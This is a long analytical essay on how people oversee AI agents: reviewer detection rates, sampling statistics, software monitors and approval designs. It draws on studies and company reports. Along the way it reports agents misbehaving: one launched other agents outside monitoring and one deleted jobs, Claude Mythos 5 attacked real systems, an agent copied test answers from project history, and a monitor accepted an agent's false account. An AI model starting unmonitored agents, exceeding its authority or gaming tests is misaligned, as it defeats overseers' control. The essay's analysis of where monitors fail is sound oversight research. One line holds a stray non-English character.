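The 0.8% figure may also be a poor guide to other work. Claude judged whether each action was reversible from limited context, and nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where agents make many edits that are easy to undo. Refund agents pay out money, so a much larger share of their decisions would become irreversible after five minutes. Even a reversible mistake does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. The extra work at the company that He and colleagues studied wasn't mostly routine either,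 since pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total.

Decisions that are trivial one by one can also be harmful together. Knight's unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a reviewer who ranked them by size would have had little reason to pick any out. Each of the secretary agent's refusals was likewise reasonable, but together they shut out students.

A supervisor can look for such patterns in summary figures, like the amount paid out each hour or the share of claims refused, which take no longer to read when there are more decisions. But Knight's staff saw a total that was plainly wrong and could not tell from it which system was causing the trades or how to stop them.

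## What reviewers catch among the decisions they do see

A reviewer can look straight at a bad decision and approve it. Her detection rate is the share of unwanted decisions she recognises among those she looks at. If she picks decisions at random, the share of all unwanted decisions that her review catches is

checked share = review coverage × detection rate.

The refund supervisor reviews 10% of decisions, so on average she can catch at most one bad decision in ten. It is harder to establish what share of the bad decisions she reviews she actually catches, because she records the same approval for bad decisions she misses as for sound ones. To measure that share, somebody has to plant bad decisions among those she reviews and count how many she catches.

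### A dangerous command among ordinary requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

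Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. Auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed. Adding reviewers like these as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

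Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. One would expect this pattern from approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as people answer one permission request after another. It could also partly reflect differences between people, since those who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

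### How far the result carries

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The source and setting of the test raise larger doubts. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a destructive command, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Developers might check more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones would probably have got past more people.

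Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. A detection rate means little without that figure, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by rejecting all commands, which would also stop the agent from getting any work done.

The software's 89% also depends on which commands were tested. In Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The software can do better than someone who clicks through prompts, but Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. The software blogger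 Simon Willison points out that even in the August test, 11% of the dangerous commands would have got through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

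### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve reflexively, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. We can't tell from the approval rate alone how many dangerous requests users catch. Suppose that one request in a hundred is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A 97% rate could come from someone who rejects every dangerous request and a few safe ones, or from someone who rejects 3% of requests at random and catches almost none of the dangerous ones.

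The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read the plans. A plan sets out in words what the agent intends to do, and users often have views about that. They probably reject many plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger.

Permission prompts give reviewers less to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them enough. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the prompt does not show.

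Many people turn permission prompts off instead of reading them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Tedious prompts can therefore reduce how many decisions people see, as well as how many problems they catch among the ones they do see. People who turn prompts off don't necessarily trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

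Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may not review the agents' actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%), and the difference remained after allowing for how much they used agents.

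These are self-reports, and approving without close review is sometimes sensible. But developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing it more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

### The refund supervisor's checked share

If the refund supervisor recognised faults at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, her checked share would be 0.10 × 0.136, or about 1.4%. If her agents made 100 bad decisions in a day, she would open about ten and recognise one or two as bad.

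The 13.6% is only an illustration. It comes from software testers looking at dangerous commands, and an unjustified refusal of a refund may be easier or harder to spot. If she caught 5% of the faults she looked at, her checked share would be 0.5%, and if she caught all of them, it would be 10%. She would also catch some faults too late to reverse them.

If she had to approve every action, her coverage would rise to 100%, and her checked share would equal her detection rate. But she would have to answer 9,600 requests for each day's worth of decisions. If her detection rate fell to 5% under that load, she would catch half as many faults as a perfect reviewer who read a random tenth of the decisions. Spending 15 seconds on each decision instead of 30 would double her coverage, but if haste halved her detection rate, her checked share would stay the same.

 

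### Why people overlook what is in front of them

Attention to a monotonous task declines with time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. After the first half-hour they missed more of the double jumps. The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% resembles this decline, but it explains few of their misses. If all 1,053 had kept up the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874.

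The rarity of problems may explain more of it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed a far larger share of the tools when few images contained one than when half did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command among many ordinary requests, so a tester who approved everything would have been right nearly every time. A supervisor could therefore catch a smaller share of a more reliable agent's faults, because those faults would be rarer.

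People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its advice even when the other instruments showed it was wrong.

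Something similar seems to happen with agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Many judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming it had followed the plan, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. So users' attention to plans may be partly wasted if they then trust the agent to carry them out.

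Finally, a supervisor may miss a fault because they lack situation awareness, meaning they don't perceive the relevant facts or don't understand what those facts imply. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with help from a computer system that then failed. Those who had relied on full automation had lower situation awareness and were slower to decide after the failure.

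The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they felt similarly distant from code they had not written. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. They rarely watched agents work, and whenever an agent revised its code, they felt they had to review all of it again.

### How automation erodes the skill to supervise it

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the people who are supposed to supervise it. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. Without the routine work, her skills fade from lack of use, and she loses her detailed sense of the current state of the process. She gets even less practice as the automation becomes more reliable. When it does fail, usually in unusual conditions, she has to do the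 hardest part of the job when she is least practised.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. It claims that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that developers and employers should treat the mental demands of supervision as seriously as the agent's abilities. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it supports its claims with very different kinds of evidence.

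| Claim | Evidence cited |
|---|---|
| Developers lose touch with code that agents write and judge it by shortcuts | Interviews with developers who use agents |
| People stop paying attention to approval requests | Accounts by Anthropic and others of people using agents; a study of bored operators of unmanned vehicles |
| People accept wrong suggestions | Mainly experiments with systems that advise but do not act |
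| Long use of automation weakens skills | Bainbridge's argument; studies of doctors and essay writers who used AI |
| Operators respond poorly when automation fails | Endsley and Kiris's experiment |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | The paper's own reasoning, supported by research on flattering chatbots |

The evidence from agents therefore shows mostly that people find supervision hard now. The claim that supervising makes people worse at supervising over the years comes from older automation and other kinds of AI. The interviews with developers can't test that claim, because each person took part only once. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by saying that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is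 a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only a study that followed supervisors over time could show whether people fail to adapt.

### A right answer by the wrong method

A reviewer may check an agent's result carefully and still miss a fault in its method, because the result is correct. In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's account of fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group.

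The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, and a less typical one would have given a wrong answer.

The lead researcher also described an error that barely shows in the output. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

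Reviewing the method takes much longer than reviewing the answer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find which two U.S. cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them.

The fieldwork comes from one laboratory and covers only faults that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often such faults occur or how often reviewers miss them. It does show that a detection rate depends on what reviewers look at. A reviewer who compared only the final figures with the expected ones could not have caught the substitute fly.

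### When reviewers do better

The scientists caught that fault because they knew how the analysis should proceed, had a record of what the agent did and took the time to read it. Expertise probably matters most when the reviewer also has such a record and reads it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes less often approved four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. But this is an association, and cautious people may be more likely both to inspect code changes and to review actions closely.

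People without technical expertise can also do far better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

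The conditions were much easier. Actions that went too far were not rare (seven of 18), the study took about 11 minutes, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Some of the misses may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of those that went too far. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributed, but the gap is a reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit of human ability.

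Reviewers may have little idea how well they are doing. Yan had another group set standing rules in advance, which blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, yet participants reported high control under every arrangement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Their success in finding defects varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not run the checks that would have exposed the hidden defects. Better displays alone may not correct this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate.

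## What a reviewed sample can show about the decisions nobody saw

Suppose the refund supervisor checks 300 decisions and finds nothing wrong. If they were a random sample, she can also conclude something about the thousands she did not open. How much depends on how many she checked and how reliably she recognises a bad decision.

### The rule of three

If a share p of all decisions is unwanted, the probability that one random check finds no unwanted decision is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally ask how large p could be before this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result is called the rule of three. If n random checks find no unwanted decisions, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

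After 300 clean checks the bound is 1%. This means that if the rate were 1% or more, she would get a clean sample at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if she finds one fault and 6.3 if she finds two.

A full day of 960 clean checks lowers the bound to 0.31%, so about 30 of the day's 9,600 decisions could still be unwanted. To show that fewer than one decision in a million is unwanted, she would need three million clean checks, which would take her twelve and a half years.

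This assumes that she recognises every fault she looks at. In practice she may miss some, so the bound becomes 3/(n × detection rate).

| Detection rate | Bound after 300 clean checks | Bound after 960 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.63% |
| 13.6%, as among Anthropic's testers | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 20% | 6.3% |

At the testers' detection rate, a clean day could still include about 220 unwanted decisions instead of 30. The correction also assumes that all faults are equally easy to spot. If she never recognises one kind of fault, her detection rate for it is zero, and clean checks can't rule out that it is common, however many she makes.

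### Checking at random or by risk

Random checks support a claim about all the decisions, but they are a slow way to find unwanted ones. If one decision in a thousand is unwanted, the agents make 9.6 unwanted decisions a day, and 960 random checks will include about one of them. The supervisor would find more by checking where she expects trouble, such as the largest refunds.

Suppose software ranks the day's decisions by risk, and the top 480 contain half of the unwanted ones while the next 480 contain another tenth. The table assumes she recognises every fault she sees.

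| How she uses her 960 checks | Unwanted decisions found, on average | What she can rule out if the random checks are clean |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.0 | More than about 30 in the whole day |
| 480 by risk, 480 at random from the rest | 5.1 | More than about 57 among the 9,120 outside the risk group |
| All by risk | 5.8 | Nothing about the other 8,640 |

With the even split, she finds nearly nine-tenths as many faults as she would by checking by risk alone, and she can still make a claim about the rest. She can also combine the two halves into one estimate. She checks everything in the risk group, so each fault there counts once. She checks only one in 19 of the other decisions, so each fault there stands for about 19. If she finds five faults in the risk group and one elsewhere, her estimate for the day is 24. That estimate is rough, because 19 of the 24 come from a single discovery.

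*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends oversampling rare but critical categories. For agents, it suggests looking at records with error messages and at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, where the model may have found an unintended shortcut.

Those signals only help with problems that somebody has anticipated. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding unanticipated ones. It splits agents' runs into single actions, has a model summarise each action, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group of runs, such as those of one model, appears more often than the others, and a person reads actions from those areas. In three collections with over 63,000 actions in total, a person following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed fault after an average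 of one, three and four actions, compared with six, 29 and 91 in random order. The tool also exposed a previously unknown flaw in a coding test that let agents copy the answers from a project's history. Once the maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

The faults in these collections were common enough for random reading to find one fairly soon, so the advantage may be different for a one-in-a-thousand fault. The method also relies on differences between groups, so comparing the ten refund agents with one another would not reveal a mistake they all made equally often.

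### Sampling whole runs

In the earlier example of clustered faults, the refund agents do 96 runs a day, each of 100 decisions, and in 1% of runs one decision in ten is unwanted. A random sample of single decisions gives a valid bound for the day it came from, but it is weaker evidence about the next day, because only 96 runs could have gone wrong. Even if the supervisor checked all 9,600 decisions perfectly and found nothing, she could only put the share of bad runs below 3/96, or about 3%.

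She also needs to read whole runs because some faults do not show in any single decision. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that many failures, such as endless loops and unused tools, are hard to see in an agent's final output but visible in its trajectory, the record of its steps. It advises developers to have experts in the field regularly read a sample of trajectories.

However, reading whole runs gives her fewer independent observations. With 960 checks, she can read nine or ten runs, so she has about a 10% chance of reading a particular bad one. If she checked ten decisions in each of the 96 runs, she would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the bad run's unwanted decisions (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Spreading her checks therefore works better for faults she can recognise from one decision. She could also combine the methods by reading the rest of a run whenever one of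 its decisions looks wrong. If she reads ten whole runs and finds no faults, she has ten independent observations for a claim about runs, not a thousand, so the bound is 30%.

### When the count starts again

At ten runs a day, the supervisor needs six weeks to show that the share of bad runs is below 1%. During that time, the shop's software provider may replace the model. She can then count her checks of the old model towards a bound for the new one only if she assumes the new one is no worse.

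Models can differ a great deal. Anthropic recreated a security exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A supervisor could not have known about this difference from the older model's record.

New instructions or a new task also restart the count. If the shop begins selling furniture, its agents will get claims about missing screws and scratched tables that none of her earlier checks covered. She should record the model version, the instructions and the type of claim with each check, so she knows which checks she can count together. One day of clean checks restores a bound of 0.31%. A bound of 0.01% takes 30,000 clean checks, or more than six weeks, so she will never reach it if something important changes every month.

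### Letting software read everything first

Software can read every decision and send the supervisor only the suspicious ones. Suppose a screen catches 90% of unwanted decisions, close to the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's auto mode blocked, and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. If one decision in a thousand is unwanted, an average day looks like this:

| | Unwanted decisions | Acceptable decisions | Total |
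|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8.6 | 95.9 | 104.5 |
| Not flagged | 1.0 | 9,494.5 | 9,495.5 |
| Total | 9.6 | 9,590.4 | 9,600 |

Only about 8% of the roughly 105 alerts are real. There are 999 acceptable decisions for every unwanted one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of the acceptable decisions produces many more false alerts than real ones.

The alerts take her about 52 minutes to read and contain nine-tenths of the unwanted decisions, whereas a whole day of random checks covers one-tenth. If she recognises 13.6% of the unwanted decisions she reads, switching from random checks to alerts would raise the share she catches from 1.4% to about 12%. She would then need to recognise more of the real alerts, which is difficult because people tend to overlook what they rarely find. If only one decision in 100,000 were unwanted, she would still get about 96 alerts a day, but only about one real alert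 every twelve working days, among more than 1,100 false ones.

### Checking the screen

The supervisor has time to check another 855 decisions, and she can choose them from those the screen did not flag. If they are all clean, she can conclude that the screen missed fewer than about 33 bad decisions that day. But even a screen that caught nothing would have missed only 9.6, so she can't tell from one day's clean sample whether the screen is good or useless. She would need nearly seven weeks of clean checks to show that it misses no more than one bad decision a day.

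Planting known faults is quicker. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic test the software that reviews their own agents' records after the event. They construct records that contain harmful actions and count how many the software flags. The paper argues that outsiders still can't judge how well the whole review process works. Anthropic reports how often its software flags planted records, but not how often the flagged records get through later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its software flagged everything its employees had flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

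The later stages matter because each can lose faults that the earlier ones caught. If a screen flags 90% of planted faults, a filter passes on half of those, and reviewers recognise half of what they receive, people catch 22.5% of the planted faults. GovAI therefore wants companies to report how many planted records reach human review and how many of those the reviewers escalate.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test, in which companies would plant flaws throughout their agents' work and count those that neither software nor people catch. American airport security already tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' flagged records.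 They warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Planted faults reveal a weakness in the screen only if they include the kind of fault it misses, and including that kind is especially difficult if the screen shares the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent reads 03/04 as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March, and so refuses the claim. A screen built on the same model may read the date the same way and approve the refusal. Adding a second screen may not help. Two screens that each miss 10% of faults together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same faults.

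This can happen with real screens. When Zhong and colleagues showed a model that an agent had searched a project's history for the answer, the model described the search as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's mistaken account of its situation. Other monitors would have caught it, which is a good reason to combine screens that work differently. The misses are also a reason for people to keep reading a random sample of what the screens pass, although this finds rare faults slowly.

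### How companies sample agent logs

The few published figures come mainly from companies that monitor their own agents. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the shares of Anthropic's internal traffic that its monitoring software read.

| Type of internal traffic | Share the software read |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses | All |
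| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling by risk in this way depends on knowing where the risk is. According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a fault confined to a single call had a 1-in-500 chance of being sampled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

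People read only a tiny fraction of the records that software checks. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records a week out of 50 to 100 million. Further filtering leaves about 50 for people to read, or at most 0.0001% of the total. They infer from OpenAI's reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs went on to further review. The rule of three doesn't apply to Anthropic's 50 records, because software selected them. Even if they were a random sample, finding no faults in a week's 50 records would only put the fault rate below 6%.

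A sample also can't include anything missing from the logs. The blog post describes an agent at Anthropic that started other agents outside the company's monitoring, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. They thought it was an accident, but couldn't confirm this without a monitoring record.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but left out some relevant records. In August, staff noticed the omission and found a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records to Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

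The four incidents consisted of seven runs. If each run had one record, a random sample of a million records would have had only about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. All seven runs came from tests built by the same outside partner, so searching those tests first would have been much more efficient. Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the wider search was thorough, because a search that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

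Another Anthropic review combined screening with a small random sample. For nearly a year, the company had left its biological safety filters off for contractors who tested and rated its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model later screened the contractors' side of these chats and flagged 1,197 records. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models' limits. Staff read all 62 of the others, plus a random 30 of the roughly 380 from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, up to about a tenth of the deliberate-testing records could still be concerning. Staff の review did not cover chats that the model hadn't flagged, so any conclusion about those depends on how well the model screened them.

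### One irreversible decision

A bound on how often faults occur does not limit how serious a single fault can be. After a day of clean checks, about 30 of the decisions the refund supervisor didn't see could still be unwanted, and one of them could have deleted the customer database. Because she checks a random tenth of the decisions, she would have only a one in ten chance of seeing that one, and even then she would probably read it after the data was gone.

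Screening everything quickly doesn't solve this either. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Only a check that holds an action until someone has judged it can prevent an irreversible mistake.

Sampling also doesn't make the supervisor feel that she made the decisions, because she opens each one only after an agent has made it. A month of clean samples could reasonably convince her that the refund desk follows her policy, which may give her a sense of control over the desk as a whole. This is an inference from the earlier experiments, none of which tested how reviewing a sample affects the sense of control.

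For some people, the lack of a feeling of control matters even if the decisions are good. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports the view that losing control over an AI is a psychological harm regardless of its other consequences.

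## Which arrangements return control to supervisors, and what each returns

A supervisor who can't read every decision can still choose which actions need her approval, what her agents may never do, how fast they work and how long she has to reverse a decision. Each of these arrangements may increase her effective control, her experienced control, both or neither. Several entries in the table rest on a single experiment or on reasoning about how the arrangement works.

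| Arrangement | Effective control | Experienced control |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | High in principle, but lost if she approves without reading | High when little is at risk, lower when the agent handles private information |
| Approval of risky actions only | High over the actions that software flags, none over those it misses | Higher than with approval of everything, in one experiment with private information |
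| Approval of plans | Over the approach, not over each step | No clear advantage |
| Review of grouped changes | Over patterns, if the group waits for her | Untested |
| Fixed permissions | Firm over actions she foresaw, none within the limits | High in one study, although the rules missed most excessive actions |
| Speed limits | Less happens before she can respond | Untested |
| Delayed or reversible actions | More of her reviews come in time, but she reads no more decisions | Untested |
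| Live displays | She notices more, with no clear gain in intervening | No significant gain |
| Handing work back | High over the work she takes on, if she is ready for it | Probably high, because she acts herself |

### Asking about everything or only about risk

Requiring approval for every action lets a supervisor stop any of them, and engineers can make the mechanism reliable. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested an approval gate for agents that control physical machines, and the gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. But the test used randomly generated approvals. A supervisor who clicks "approve" without reading provides no better a check than random approval, even if the gate works well.

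Many harnesses therefore prompt the supervisor about only some actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in a study of 450 people in the United States. Each participant had an agent speak for them in a simulated group chat, either a weekly meeting with colleagues or a family discussion about a trip. Beforehand, participants supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know.

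The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups of 50, one for each combination of three levels of autonomy and three levels of access to this information. An agent with no autonomy needed approval for every message. One with risk-dependent autonomy sent most messages itself, but held back any in which a second model detected possibly sensitive information. A fully autonomous agent sent everything while the participant watched. Depending on the group, the agent could see all of a participant's information, only the non-sensitive parts, or none.

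When agents could see everything, people who approved only risky messages trusted the agent more and rated their control 0.48 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84) than people who approved every message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them. Another possible reason is that an agent seems to respond to a person's concerns when it stops at the messages that person would worry about.

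This advantage did not hold in every condition. People were most likely to feel in control (86%) when they approved every message from agents that had no access to sensitive information, and least likely (42%) when they watched fully autonomous agents that could see everything.

People could feel in control and still miss problems. Every agent with full access wrote at least one message containing something its user had marked as private, but only 94 of the 150 users (62.7%) noticed. The share who noticed was 68% with risk-dependent autonomy, 62% with approval of every message and 58% with full autonomy. The difference between 68% and 62% is only three people (34 and 31 out of 50) and could easily be due to chance, though Zhang and colleagues count it as a benefit of asking only about risk.

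Acting on the problem matters more than noticing it. Of the 34 people who noticed under risk-dependent autonomy, 28 removed at least one sensitive item. Of the 31 who noticed while approving everything, 30 did. So 56% of the risk-dependent group and 60% of the approve-everything group protected something private. Asking only about risky messages raised experienced control, but there is no sign that it raised effective control. It gave about the same protection with fewer interruptions, which would matter far more over 9,600 decisions than over the five messages each agent wrote here.

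Risk-dependent autonomy also made people rely on the software that detected the risk. Across all 2,250 messages, that software missed sensitive information in 61 and raised three false alarms. When it missed sensitive information under risk-dependent autonomy, the message went out without anyone's approval.

### Approving a plan

A person who approves a plan decides, before the agent starts, what it will try to do. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so they seem to take plan approval more seriously. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also drafted plans with their agents, because agents left entirely alone often filled gaps in the instructions badly.

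A plan leaves out the details of each step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action. If a supervisor approves a plan to refund everyone who received a cracked kettle, she won't see the agent later type $450 instead of $45.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of overseeing agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants and live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success in correcting a problematic action as much once it was visible.

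Planning therefore seems to prevent problems more than it helps people deal with them. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences were in trust. Chen and colleagues also found that, even with a control available, people intervened only when they recognised, while the agent was working, that a particular moment called for their judgement.

### Limits that work without the supervisor's attention

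Fixed permissions restrict an agent even when nobody is watching. If the harness blocks any refund above $200, that limit holds even if a summary omits the rule from the text the model reads. But permissions cover only actions that somebody foresaw. An agent could wrongly refuse every claim from one town without exceeding them.

Fixed permissions can also feel more protective than they are. In the study of a simulated assistant described earlier, people who set standing rules reported a high level of control, even though the rules missed most of the assistant's excessive actions.

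Speed limits reduce how much agents can do before anyone responds. Suppose the refund supervisor needs 20 minutes to notice a fault, understand it and stop it. Her agents make 400 decisions in that time at full speed, but only 100 at quarter speed. Quarter speed would also raise her review coverage from 10% to 40%, but the agents would need four days to do a day's work. She could instead cap only the total amount they can pay out in an hour. A cap somewhat above the normal amount would rarely delay ordinary refunds, but would quickly stop a fault that multiplied payments.

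### Time to change a decision

A supervisor has more effective control if decisions take effect later. In the earlier queue example, a supervisor who received 108 decisions an hour finished 37% of her reviews after the five minutes allowed for cancelling a refund. If the shop waited 20 minutes before paying, she would finish only about 2% of her reviews too late. She would read no more decisions, but she could change nearly all of them.

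*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions where the task allows it, such as saving a draft, doing a trial run, moving a file to a recycle bin or making a change in stages. This recommendation rests on a design argument rather than a test. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone whatever the software does.

A delay also lets the supervisor judge decisions in groups. Suppose the shop releases refund decisions in batches of 800, which the agents take 40 minutes to make. While they work on the next batch, she has time to check 80 random decisions from the last one and look at its totals. If 5% of the decisions in a batch are wrong, her sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If she finds an error, she can hold the whole batch and look for the cause.

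This gives her control over widespread faults, but little over rare ones, since she still reads only a tenth of the decisions. It also depends on her recognising the faults she reads. If she caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, her chance of spotting at least one in that batch would fall to about 42%. Each decision would wait 40 to 80 minutes, which is fine for a refund but too slow for many other tasks.

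### Seeing more of what agents do

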